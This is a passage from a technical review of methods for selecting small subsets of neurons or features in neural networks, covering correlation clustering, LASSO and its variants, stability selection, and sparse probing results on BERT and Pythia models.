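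Their full procedure also drops layers before clustering. For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, they found that the input embeddings and the first two layers were enough, which reduced 9,984 neurons to 2,304 (three layers of 768 each). Clustering and selection then reduced these to 300. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.8% after the first reduction and to 93.9% after the second. The starting accuracy differs slightly from the one above because it comes from a separate experiment. Although accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points overall, the classifier makes about 27% more errors, since its error rate rises from 4.8% to 6.1%. The errors could easily be concentrated in rare word classes, which an average over all words would not show.

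When they applied the selection step to all 9,984 neurons, ten were enough to judge whether two questions mean the same thing with 90.8% accuracy, compared with 91.2% using all of them. This is less surprising given that they had already fine-tuned BERT on this task and read the neurons at the token the model uses to give its answer. Fine-tuning pushes the network to make the answer easy to read there, so the ten neurons show where the answer ends up but not much about how BERT computes it.

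### Random subsets

Dalvi and colleagues keep 1,488 neurons but don't report how well a random set of the same size would do, which is the obvious comparison. Other researchers have since run this kind of test on different models.

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues trained linear probes on random subsets of the neurons in the last hidden layer of image classifiers. In a ResNet-50 with 2,048 such neurons, probes on a random 20% came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Different random subsets gave very similar results. For large enough k, k random neurons did about as well as the first k principal components of the whole layer. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Takeshita and colleagues randomly removed up to half of the dimensions of text embeddings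 with only minor losses in retrieval and classification.

This can happen without any copies. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons is a random weighted sum of the same ten independent signals. Two neurons then have a typical |r| of about 0.3 (1/√10), so few pairs look alike. But almost any ten neurons determine all ten signals, and therefore the other 990 neurons, because they give ten equations in ten unknowns. If the neurons were noisy, one would need more than ten, but still far fewer than 1,000. A typical correlation of 0.3 is also about the level needed for a merge at a cut-off of 0.7.

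Two further results from Nanda and colleagues suggest that the redundant neurons are not copies of one another. In the same ResNet-50 layer, they could discard 90% of the neurons and keep 90% of the full layer's performance on CIFAR-10, but they could discard only 20% to keep the same share of performance on a dataset with 102 kinds of flowers. Copies could be discarded for both tasks. They also tested networks trained with a penalty on correlations between neurons, and random subsets of those neurons did just as well, so correlated neurons are apparently not necessary for a small subset to suffice.

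Correlation grouping probably still beats random selection when the subset has to be very small or when one large group of similar units would dominate a random draw. But the comparison with random selection is missing for BERT and XLNet, so it is unclear how much of the 85% reduction is due to the clustering.

### Grouping by weights

One can also group units by their weights instead of their activations on a sample of inputs. In *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks*, Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada (2019) compute the cosine between the incoming weight vectors of each pair of units. They merge clusters with average linkage as long as the average cosine stays above a threshold, so a higher threshold merges fewer units. They then pick one unit at random from each cluster and count the rest as redundant. They don't take the absolute value of the cosine, so units with opposite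 weights remain separate.

The appeal is that weights don't depend on a text sample. Two units with identical incoming weights and biases have identical activations on every possible input, which no correlation on a finite sample can guarantee. For units that are merely similar, the link is looser. If two units have weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ and their inputs have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the correlation between them, before any nonlinear function acts on them, is

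$$r = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}$$

The correlation between two units equals the cosine similarity of their weights only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Inputs in a real network usually don't meet these conditions, so units with perpendicular weights can be strongly correlated, and units with similar weights can have a correlation lower than their cosine similarity.

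Ayinde and colleagues find more redundancy in wider and deeper networks. In VGG-type image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the share of redundant units at a threshold of 0.7 rises from 12.8% with 8 convolutional layers to 60.3% with 16. Test accuracy is highest with 10 layers, so at least some of the extra layers add similar filters without improving accuracy. (A filter is a convolutional network's equivalent of a neuron. It applies the same weights at each position in an image.) The study only counts redundant units and doesn't test what happens when they are removed.

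An earlier experiment did. Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning*, kept one random filter per cluster, deleted the others from the network and retrained it. They also included a control that deleted the same number of filters at random:

| Network | Error before pruning | One filter kept per cluster | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
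| VGG-16 | 6.20% | 6.33% | 6.70% |
| ResNet-56 | 6.61% | 6.88% | 6.94% |
| ResNet-110 | 6.35% | 6.73% | 7.41% |

Clustering did better each time, but the gap for ResNet-56 is only 0.06 percentage points, or six of the 10,000 test images. The comparison also somewhat favors clustering, because the VGG-16 threshold, 0.54, was chosen for giving the lowest test error. Retraining lets the remaining filters compensate for the deleted ones, so these error rates measure whether the smaller network can relearn the task and don't show that the deleted filters duplicated the ones that stayed.

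This method always requires some retraining, because it deletes the outgoing weights of the pruned filters instead of adding them to those of the filter it keeps. *CUP* (2019) treats similar outgoing weights as a separate reason for merging. Units with the same outgoing weights affect the next layer only through the sum of their activations, even if they respond to different inputs. CUP therefore clusters filters on their incoming and outgoing weights together. RoyChowdhury and colleagues instead replace each group of similar filters with their mean, according to *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

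Grouping units by what they respond to can give very different clusters from grouping them by what they affect. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, 2022) clustered the hidden units of small fully connected networks using several measures of each type. Measures of the same type usually agreed on the clusters, but the two types showed little agreement with each other. Correlation grouping uses only the units' responses, so units in the same cluster may not have similar effects, at least in networks like these.

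### Groups as functional modules

*Emergent Specialization* (2025) interprets clusters of correlated neurons as groups that work together, rather than as redundant units. It applies almost the same method as Dalvi and colleagues to language-model neurons that affect the prediction of rare tokens. It computes Pearson correlations, converts them into distances that ignore sign, and clusters the neurons hierarchically, but it uses Ward linkage, which merges the clusters that add least to the variance within groups. A researcher who shares this interpretation would want to keep the whole group and study it, whereas Dalvi and colleagues would keep one member.

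Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such groups are meaningful units of a network in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They linked the neurons of image classifiers either by squared Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and so doesn't assume a linear relationship, or by the size of the weights between them. They then clustered the neurons, split the clusters by layer, and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

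One test removed an entire group and measured the drop in accuracy. Unusually many correlated groups were important by this measure. On average, removing a correlated group did more damage than removing a random one in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, but slightly less in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. Another test generated an image to activate all the neurons in a group as strongly as possible. In the CIFAR-10 networks, correlated groups responded about twice as strongly to their image as random groups did to theirs, compared with about 10–20% more strongly for ImageNet. The correlated groups didn't specialise in particular classes, since removing one usually affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group.

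The image test is a bit circular for groups based on correlation, since neurons that activate together on ordinary images are likely to respond together to an artificial one. It is more convincing for the groups based on weights, which also did well in most networks. The removal test doesn't show whether a group's members are copies of one another or each do a different part of the job, because removing the whole group does damage in both cases. Telling these cases apart requires removing only some of the members.

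*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests a group of six neurons that handles the word "an" before a vowel. The experiment switches off all other MLP neurons in the group's six layers, except for some that are always active, and then tries all 64 on/off combinations of the six. KL divergence measures how far the next-token predictions move from those of the intact model, and is zero when they are identical. The divergence is 4.56 with none of the six neurons active, 0.06 with all of them, and 0.68 with only the most important one. If that neuron is off, some of the other five can make up for its loss.

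The paper calls this "redundant voting", because the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another. A randomly chosen neuron would therefore represent this group poorly, even though its members overlap a lot. Keeping only the best neuron preserves most of the behaviour, but the divergence is still more than ten times that of the full group. Redundancy also varies between groups, so applying these numbers to another group requires repeating the experiment.

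### Selection by mapping entropy

Clustering chooses representatives one group at a time. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, propose to score a whole subset at once, again without using labels. They reduce each neuron's activation to its sign, so that every input produces a pattern such as (+, −, +). If one drops some neurons, patterns that differ only in those neurons become indistinguishable. Mele and colleagues take the total probability of each set of merged patterns and spread it equally over the set. The mapping entropy measures how far the result is from the original distribution:

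$$S = \sum_{\phi} p(\phi)\,\log\frac{p(\phi)}{\bar{p}(\phi)}$$

Here $p(\phi)$ is the share of inputs that produce pattern φ, and $\bar{p}(\phi)$ is the share after merging and spreading. The best subset of a given size has the lowest S. One can check every subset for small layers, and Mele and colleagues use a randomised search for larger ones.

They first tried this on networks where they knew the right answer. A small "teacher" network had two hidden neurons, and a "student" had ten, five for each teacher neuron. When the neurons in each group were exact copies, the best pair contained one from each group. But when the researchers perturbed the copies slightly, so that the weights within a group still had a cosine of about 0.99, both neurons in the best pair came from the same group, leaving the other teacher neuron unrepresented. In a student trained in the ordinary way, covering both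 groups evenly took four neurons. With five teacher neurons and 25 student neurons, even coverage took 15.

Mele and colleagues interpret the larger numbers as a measure of how far the student's neurons are from exact copies. The definition of S suggests a less favorable explanation, which is that S can favor keeping near-copies over unrelated neurons. If the signs of neurons a and b agree on 90% of inputs, neuron c is unrelated to both, and each neuron is positive half the time, then dropping c merges patterns that are equally common. Spreading their probability equally changes nothing, so S is zero. Dropping b merges patterns with relative frequencies of 90% and 10%, which gives an S of 0.37. The best pair is therefore a and b, so the selection discards c and keeps both near-copies, the opposite of what someone removing duplicates wants.

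Keeping only the selected neurons still usually preserved accuracy better than keeping a random subset of the same size, especially when the subset was small. Mele and colleagues tested this in two networks with 30 hidden neurons, one trained on synthetic data and the other on telling the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart. For the digits, the advantage was clearest between 3 and 12 neurons, and on the synthetic task it had disappeared by 22. The synthetic network contains two populations of neurons, either of which can separate the classes on its own, and the selected subsets came almost entirely from one population or the other. Keeping similar neurons reduces accuracy only slightly in such a network, but it could reduce it a lot where different neurons carry different features.

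Mele and colleagues compared mapping entropy only with random selection, so it is unclear whether it does better than correlation grouping. They leave transformers to future work. Applying mapping entropy to SAE latents would require replacing the sign with whether the latent fires, because latents are never negative.

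## How LASSO chooses among correlated units

After grouping correlated units, analysts usually fit LASSO to select a short list from those that remain. Robert Tibshirani introduced LASSO in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996) to combine the strengths of subset selection, which keeps only a few variables, and ridge regression, which keeps them all but shrinks their coefficients. LASSO selects reliably when the variables are nearly uncorrelated, which is rarely true of activations.

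### Why coefficients reach exactly zero

Suppose the activation matrix X has n rows, the target y has one value per row, and the analyst has centred everything and rescaled each unit to variance 1. LASSO finds the coefficients β that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - X\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

The first term is half the average squared prediction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. Tibshirani originally wrote the penalty as an equivalent limit on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

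Whether a unit's coefficient is zero depends on the unit's covariance with the residual, the part of y that the regression hasn't yet explained. Call this covariance $c_j = \frac{1}{n}x_j^\top(y - X\beta)$. The coefficients are a solution if every unit meets one of two conditions:

$$c_j = \lambda\,\text{sign}(\beta_j)\ \text{ if } \beta_j \neq 0, \qquad |c_j| \le \lambda\ \text{ if } \beta_j = 0$$

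These conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, as *When can you trust feature selection?* (2023) notes in a review of standard facts about LASSO.

Raising a coefficient from zero to a small value δ lowers the error term by about $c_j\delta$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda\delta$. If $c_j$ is below λ, the penalty rises by more than the error falls, so the coefficient stays at exactly zero. For example, with a single unit whose covariance with the target is 0.3, LASSO gives a coefficient of 0.2 when λ = 0.1 and zero when λ = 0.5. Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients instead. For small δ, $\delta^2$ is negligible next to δ, so a small change always lowers the error by more than it raises the penalty, and coefficients almost never end up at zero.

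With several units, each selected unit explains part of the target. This reduces the covariance between the residual and any similar unit, often to below λ, which is how LASSO leaves out near-copies. For yes/no labels, analysts usually add the same penalty to a logistic regression. The conditions then have the same form, with the label minus the predicted probability as the residual.

LASSO also can't select more variables than there are rows of data, as Zou and Hastie (2005) point out in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. With 100 labelled sentences and BERT-base's 9,984 units, it selects at most 100 units, however many carry information about the label.

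### Copies and near-copies

If two units are exact copies, ordinary regression can give them coefficients such as (5, −4). LASSO rules this out because it penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is 9 for (5, −4) but only 1 for the equivalent (1, 0). But (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all have the same penalty. Zou and Hastie prove that any such split of the coefficient is optimal, so the data don't determine which unit LASSO selects.

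When two units are exact copies, the solver determines which one LASSO selects. Coordinate descent, a common solver, updates one coefficient at a time. If it starts from zero, the copy in the earlier column gets the whole coefficient. The other copy's covariance with the residual is then exactly λ, which is not enough to move its coefficient from zero. Swapping the two columns would reverse the selection.

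Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows that a LASSO problem has either one solution or infinitely many. In an example with 5 rows and 10 columns, two algorithms were run at the same penalty, and one selected four variables while the other selected three of those four. All solutions to a given problem make the same predictions for the rows in the data, and no variable has a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative coefficient in another. He also shows how to compute the range of each coefficient over all solutions, so an analyst can check which units have a nonzero coefficient in every solution.

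The LASSO solution is unique with probability one if the data come from a continuous distribution. That assumption is reasonable for many neurons but not for SAE latents, which are exactly zero on most inputs. If two rare latents fire only on the same single text in the sample, standardising makes their columns identical. The choice between them then depends on the solver, even if they would behave quite differently on other texts.

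When units are near-copies, LASSO usually has a unique solution, but sampling noise determines which unit it contains. Suppose two units have a correlation of 0.98, and each has a true correlation of 0.5 with a target of variance 1. In a sample of 1,000 rows, their sample correlations with the target typically differ by about 0.006, so they might be 0.503 and 0.497. As the analyst lowers the penalty from a high value, the unit with 0.503 enters first. When its coefficient has grown to β, its covariance with the residual is 0.503 − β, and the other unit's is 0.497 − 0.98β. These become equal only when β reaches 0.3, at a penalty of 0.203. At any penalty between 0.203 and 0.503, LASSO selects only the first unit because of a difference of 0.006, and a new sample could easily reverse the choice.

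Statisticians had long observed this behaviour, but Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, give what they believe is the first proof. In their setting, the target depends on an important signal that the analyst sees only through two noisy copies, and on a weaker one that the analyst sees directly. As the penalty falls, LASSO very probably selects one copy, then the weaker signal, and only later the other copy. Each copy is equally likely to come first. The proof requires the noise to shrink as the sample grows, so it applies only to very close copies.

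A unit's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it has little to do with the label. An analyst can test this by refitting on a different half of the data, or by removing the selected unit and checking whether LASSO selects a similar one instead.

### The irrepresentable condition

When the cause is sampling noise, one might hope that more data would help. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, show that LASSO can also select the wrong variables from an unlimited amount of data. They assume that y is a weighted sum of a few relevant variables plus independent noise, and ask when LASSO identifies exactly those variables and the signs of their coefficients. Let S be the set of relevant variables, N the others, $C_{SS}$ the covariances among the relevant ones, and $C_{NS}$ the covariances between the two sets. The irrepresentable condition is

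$$\left|\,C_{NS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\,\text{sign}(\beta_S)\right| < 1$$

for every variable in N. To check it for one irrelevant variable, regress that variable on the relevant ones, flip the sign of each coefficient whose variable has a negative effect on y, and add the coefficients up. The sum must lie strictly between −1 and 1. Apart from a technicality about values that approach 1 in the limit, the condition is both necessary and sufficient for LASSO to select the right variables as the sample grows.

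Their main example has three variables. The variables x1 and x2 are independent, each with variance 1, and the other two quantities are

$$y = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad x_3 = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}e$$

where e is separate noise with variance 1. The variable x3 has no effect of its own on y. Regressing it on x1 and x2 gives coefficients of 2/3 and 2/3, and both true effects are positive, so the condition's value is 4/3, above the limit of 1.

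The covariance of x3 with y is 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 3.33, while x1 and x2 have covariances of 2 and 3. LASSO therefore selects x3 first. In a very large sample, the optimality conditions give these coefficients as the penalty falls:

| Penalty λ | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

At a penalty of λ = 0.67, LASSO gives x1 a coefficient of 0 and x3 a coefficient of 2, although the true coefficients are 2 for x1 and 0 for x3. At smaller penalties, the coefficient of x3 is 3λ, so it reaches 0 only at λ = 0, and no positive penalty selects just x1 and x2.

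LASSO selects x3 because doing so lowers the penalty. Reproducing the useful part of x3 with x1 and x2 takes coefficients that add up to 4/3, whereas x3 supplies the same thing, plus a little noise, with a coefficient of 1. More data doesn't help because these coefficients depend on the true correlations. The outcome also depends on the signs of the true coefficients. If they are −2 and 3, the condition's value is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, and LASSO with a suitable penalty correctly leaves x3 out.

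A network could easily contain such a unit. One unit might respond to insults, another to complaints and a third to both. If a hostility score depends on the first two, LASSO may select the third. Its correlation with each of the others is only 0.67 in the example, so a correlation cut-off of 0.8 would not group it with either. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) gives a similar example with two independent relevant variables whose true coefficients are equal. LASSO fails there if an irrelevant variable has a correlation above 0.5 with both.

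The condition always holds when there is only one relevant variable and no other variable duplicates it exactly. It soon becomes hard to meet as the number of relevant variables, q, grows. Zhao and Yu show that it holds if all correlations stay safely below 1/(2q − 1) in absolute value. For ten relevant units, this limit is 0.053. Many datasets can satisfy the condition without staying below the limit, but Zhao and Yu note that correlations in real data will rarely be that small when q is large.

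They also checked how often randomly generated covariance matrices satisfy the condition. With 32 variables, 83% of the matrices satisfied it when 4 variables were relevant, but only 22% did when 8 were. With 256 variables, of which 64 were relevant, none of the 1,000 matrices did. These percentages don't apply to networks, because activations don't have random covariances, but they suggest that the condition is hard to meet for a feature that needs many units.

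### Accurate predictions from the wrong units

LASSO can predict well even when it selects the wrong variables. In the example with three variables, a penalty of 0.1 gives coefficients of 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3 instead of 2, 3 and 0. The resulting error in the predictions has a variance of 0.03, compared with 13 for the part of y that x1 and x2 determine. As the penalty approaches zero, the coefficients and predictions approach the correct ones, but x3 remains selected. Zhao and Yu therefore distinguish consistent estimation, in which the coefficients converge to their true values, from consistent selection, in which the set of selected variables converges to the true set.

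Analysts often choose the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and picking the λ that gives the best predictions on the rest. This suits prediction but tends to select too many variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed this using data on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples, where the outcome was the rate of vitamin B2 production. They shuffled all but six of the genes across samples, so the shuffled genes could have no real relationship with the outcome. LASSO with a cross-validated penalty still selected 14 of the shuffled genes.

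The set of variables that predicts best can also differ from the set in the true model, even without any flaw in the penalty. Faletto and Bien show that a close copy of an important hidden signal can predict better than a variable that is in the true model but has a weaker effect. The copy is then the better choice for prediction, even though it has no effect of its own.

Guarantees about selection also assume that a small set of units produced the label. In a probing experiment, the label usually comes from human annotators or from the text instead. The regression still returns a list of units, but it is unclear what would make that list correct. At most, the list can be sufficient, meaning that a probe on those units predicts about as well as a probe on all of them.

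### LASSO on a difference code

The sentiment and sarcasm units from the discussion of redundancy are a harder case, because the target lies in the small difference between them. With the sarcasm signal e rescaled to variance 1, the units are

$$a = s + 0.1e, \qquad b = s - 0.1e$$

where s is sentiment, also with variance 1. The two units determine sarcasm exactly, since e = 5a − 5b. However, a has a covariance of only 0.1 with e, and b has a covariance of −0.1. At any penalty of 0.1 or more, LASSO selects nothing, and the analyst could conclude that these units carry no information about sarcasm.

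Below that threshold, LASSO selects both units, with coefficients of 5 − 50λ and −(5 − 50λ). The pair explains 75% of the variance in sarcasm at a penalty of 0.05 and 99% at 0.01. Cross-validation on a large, clean dataset with only these two units would therefore find the code. It is harder to find in practice because analysts who want a short list use a high penalty, and because LASSO must also choose among thousands of other units.

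Suppose the dataset also has a unit c that responds weakly to sarcasm, with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with e, and is unrelated to s. It explains only 9% of the variance in sarcasm, while a and b together explain all of it. At any penalty between about 0.094 and 0.3, LASSO still selects c alone. The irrepresentable condition fails here with a value of 3, so LASSO keeps c however small the positive penalty, although c adds nothing once a and b are included. LASSO disfavors the pair because it penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which must be 10 for a and b to explain sarcasm fully.

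Rescaling the units doesn't help, because both already have a variance close to 1. Replacing them with their rescaled sum and difference would solve the problem, but only an analyst who already suspected a difference code would know which units to combine.

### Elastic net

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed, adds a ridge penalty to LASSO:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - X\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_j|\beta_j| + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

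The squared term breaks the tie between exact copies. Coefficients of (0.5, 0.5) have a sum of squares of 0.5, compared with 1 for (1, 0), so identical units get identical coefficients. For near-copies with correlation ρ and coefficients of the same sign, Zou and Hastie prove that the coefficients differ by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}$$

when the target has variance 1. At a correlation of 0.98 and $\lambda_2 = 1$, the limit is 0.2. They call this the grouping effect. It means that correlated units tend to enter or leave the model together.

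In one of their simulations, 15 of 40 variables were relevant, in three groups of five near-copies. Across 50 datasets, each with 50 rows for fitting the model, LASSO selected a median of 11 variables and the elastic net 16, close to the true 15. The elastic net's prediction error was also about a quarter lower. This simulation suits the elastic net well, because every member of a group has the same true coefficient.

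The elastic net pushes similar units toward similar coefficients, but a difference code needs very different ones. *On grouping effect of elastic net* (Zhou, 2013) shows that the limit on the difference between coefficients also applies when they have opposite signs. For the sarcasm pair and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the two coefficients can differ by at most about 2, but recovering sarcasm exactly takes a difference of 10. With $\lambda_1 = 0.01$, adding this ridge penalty cuts the variance that the pair explains from 99% to 28%. Zou and Hastie recommend multiplying the final coefficients by $1+\lambda_2$ to undo some of the shrinkage, but this raises the explained variance only to 30%.

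Spreading weight across correlated units can also mislead an analyst who ranks units by coefficient, as Dalvi and colleagues do with BERT's neurons. If ten near-copies split a total coefficient of 1, each gets about 0.1 and ranks below a single unit with a coefficient of 0.3, even though the signal they share matters more. Adding up the coefficients within each cluster before ranking avoids this, as long as those coefficients have the same sign and the units are on the same scale.

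### Selecting whole groups

If the analyst has already clustered the units, the regression can select clusters instead of single units. *Correlated variables in regression* (Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues, 2012) compares two ways to do this.

The simpler method averages the units in each cluster and applies LASSO to the averages. They find it works well when each cluster is tight and contains at most one relevant unit, or when clusters are only weakly related. It also assumes that the effects within a cluster don't cancel. *Efficient Clustering of Correlated Variables and Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2016) recommends averages when the coefficients in a cluster have the same sign, and group LASSO when they nearly cancel. In the sarcasm pair, the coefficients cancel completely. The average of a and b is exactly s, so no regression on the averages can detect sarcasm.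 Keeping one unit to represent the pair is barely better.

Group LASSO keeps all the units but penalises each group as a whole. Bühlmann and colleagues use a version that, scaled to match the LASSO formula above, minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - X\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_g \sqrt{m_g}\,\frac{\lVert X_g\beta_g\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $m_g$ is the number of units in group g, and $X_g$ and $\beta_g$ are their activations and coefficients. The penalty applies to the size of the group's combined contribution to the prediction. Either all the units in a group get nonzero coefficients or none do.

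This version of group LASSO suits the sarcasm pair. The combined contribution 5a − 5b equals e, which has size 1, so the penalty is only √2 × λ, or about 1.4λ, instead of 10λ. The regression therefore selects the pair whenever λ is below 0.71. The more common version penalises the size of the coefficients, $\sqrt{m_g}\,\lVert\beta_g\rVert_2$. Its penalty for the pair is 10λ, the same as LASSO's, so it selects nothing when λ is 0.1 or more. Bühlmann and colleagues consider their version much more appropriate for strongly correlated variables.

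Group LASSO's results depend on how the units are clustered. It finds the sarcasm pair easily only if a and b are in the same cluster, and it can miss a small code in a large cluster, because the penalty on a group of 100 units is ten times the penalty on a single unit for the same contribution. It also selects every member of a cluster even if only one matters. Bühlmann and colleagues accept this because they would rather include irrelevant variables than miss relevant ones. The result is a list of clusters worth studying, which may be long.

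They also propose forming the clusters by canonical correlation, which is the highest correlation possible between a weighted sum of the units in one cluster and a weighted sum of the units in another. It detects dependence that doesn't show up between any two units, such as one unit being the sum of two others. However, it needs plenty of data, because when two clusters together contain more units than there are rows, their canonical correlation is typically 1 even if they are unrelated.

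### Best-subset selection

Best-subset selection drops the penalty on coefficient size and limits only the number of units. Among all sets of at most k units, it chooses the one with the smallest squared error:

$$\min_\beta\ \lVert y - X\beta\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to at most } k \text{ nonzero coefficients}$$

This fixes both of the failures above. With k = 2, the best subset in the three-variable example is x1 and x2, which together leave only noise unexplained. In the sarcasm example, it is a and b, because coefficients of 5 and −5 are penalized no more than small ones. The best subset can change with k, though. In the three-variable example, x3 is the best choice at k = 1 but drops out at k = 2. So the unit that best predicts a label on its own may not belong to the best larger subset.

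The main obstacle is computation. Searching all 50 million pairs of BERT-base's neurons is manageable, but there are about 8 × 10^17 sets of five. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that the search quickly becomes infeasible even with algorithms that skip large parts of it. In practice, researchers use approximations, as Gurnee and colleagues do when they look for such subsets with probes that use only a few neurons.

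Zhao and Yu discuss a compromise that other statisticians had proposed, which is to make a first selection with LASSO and then search for the best subset within it. This chose the correct model consistently in their simulations. It should work for the three-variable example, because LASSO selects x1 and x2 at a low penalty, along with x3. The search can't recover a pair of units that the first selection left out, so the first penalty has to be low enough to keep them.

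According to Zhao and Yu, traditional methods that search all subsets and penalize each extra variable select the true set of variables as the sample grows. For finite samples, Zou and Hastie warn that best-subset selection is extremely variable, because a small change in the data can replace one subset with a completely different one. Near-copies make this worse. If ten units are near-copies of one signal and ten are near-copies of another, 100 pairs predict almost equally well, and which pair is selected depends on noise.

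### Stability selection

Since small changes in the data can change the list, one can repeat the selection many times and keep what recurs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call this stability selection:

1. Draw a random half of the rows.
2. Fit LASSO and record which units it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the units whose selection frequency exceeds a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

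The method comes with a limit on the expected number of false selections V. If there are p units and LASSO selects q of them in an average run, then

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

With 10,000 units, 50 selections per run and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 0.31 false selections. The proof makes the mild assumption that LASSO does no worse than random guessing. It also makes the stronger assumption that all irrelevant units are statistically interchangeable, which fails if some of them resemble relevant units and others don't. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the limit held up well on two biological datasets where this stronger assumption was probably false. The proof also requires independent rows, so an analyst working with tokens should at least keep those from the same document together when splitting the data.

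In the vitamin data with shuffled genes, the four highest-ranked genes were all unshuffled. But a stable choice can still be wrong. In the example with three variables, LASSO selects x3 in essentially every half of a large dataset, so x3 would pass any threshold. Meinshausen and Bühlmann therefore also increase the penalty on a random set of variables in each run. In their own example with two relevant variables and one irrelevant one, this method still selected the relevant variables almost every time, but selected the irrelevant one much less often. On the vitamin data, it ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one. Their proof assumes that no small set of variables is close to linearly dependent, so it does not cover variables that are near-copies of each other.

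Near-copies cause a different problem for stability selection. If LASSO selects one of ten near-copies at random in each run, each is selected in about 10% of runs, far below the threshold. Faletto and Bien simulated this with 200 rows and 100 variables, of which ten were near-copies of the most important signal, ten were weaker signals and 80 were noise. Any one of the near-copies would have been the best single predictor, but they ranked below many of the weaker signals. An analyst using this method on a network could miss a feature because many units represent it.

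Faletto and Bien's solution is to count how often LASSO selects at least one member of a cluster. For the ten near-copies, this frequency would be close to 100%. Faletto and Bien then represent each important cluster by an average of its members, weighted by how often LASSO selected each one. The analyst has to supply the clusters. Averaging is safe for close copies but not for a difference code. The selection frequencies within a cluster also don't show which member matters most, since near-copies of equal quality differ in frequency only by chance.

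## What sparse subsets have shown in language models

Researchers have applied most of these selection methods, or simpler ones, to language models. They usually measure how well a few neurons or latents predict a label. They check far less often whether a different method, sample or SAE would have selected different neurons or latents.

### Probes limited to k neurons

The broadest study of individual neurons, by Gurnee and colleagues in 2023, used seven Pythia models (open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and more than 100 yes/no labels, such as whether a text is in French or a token is a verb. For each label and each MLP layer, they trained probes limited to k neurons, lowering k from 256 to 1. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the probe flags).

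"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" used two methods to choose the k neurons available to a probe. For larger k, it fitted a probe, kept the neurons with the largest coefficients, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time. For small k, it used an algorithm that finds the best subset and proves that no other subset of that size does better. This only partly solves the computational problem with best-subset selection because, to save time, the paper first discarded all but the neurons with the largest differences in average activation between classes. The proof covers only the neurons that pass this filter, which can exclude neurons that are useful only in combination.

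In the middle layers, a single neuron was often enough to detect a feature. One neuron fires almost only on French text, and another fires on the word "return" only in code written in Go. But a neuron can track a feature closely without mattering much to the network. Setting one neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by only 0.2% in the largest. Other neurons in the largest model may carry the same information, though this experiment can't confirm that.

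Early layers were different, as the earlier example of "social security" shows. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to one of 21 such compound words, but not to other phrases containing just one of its two parts. Many neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly, but only because the datasets lacked the unrelated phrases that also activated them. On a wider range of text, separating "social security" from nearly everything else required summing the activations of three neurons.

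The same thing happened with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 above 0.95 on the probing dataset, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations on ordinary text. The rest were on section headings, which are rare enough that a random sample of non-titles contains few of them. So a subset can be sufficient for a dataset without being specific to the feature the analyst had in mind.

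When one neuron predicts a label poorly but several predict it well, the network may store the feature in superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues point out two other explanations. The label may be a union of narrower features, as when "athlete" covers several sports that each have their own neuron. Or it may be a combination of features, such as "living female soccer player", with one neuron for each part. A union is fairly easy to recognise because only one of its neurons fires for each athlete, but this check doesn't work for combinations.

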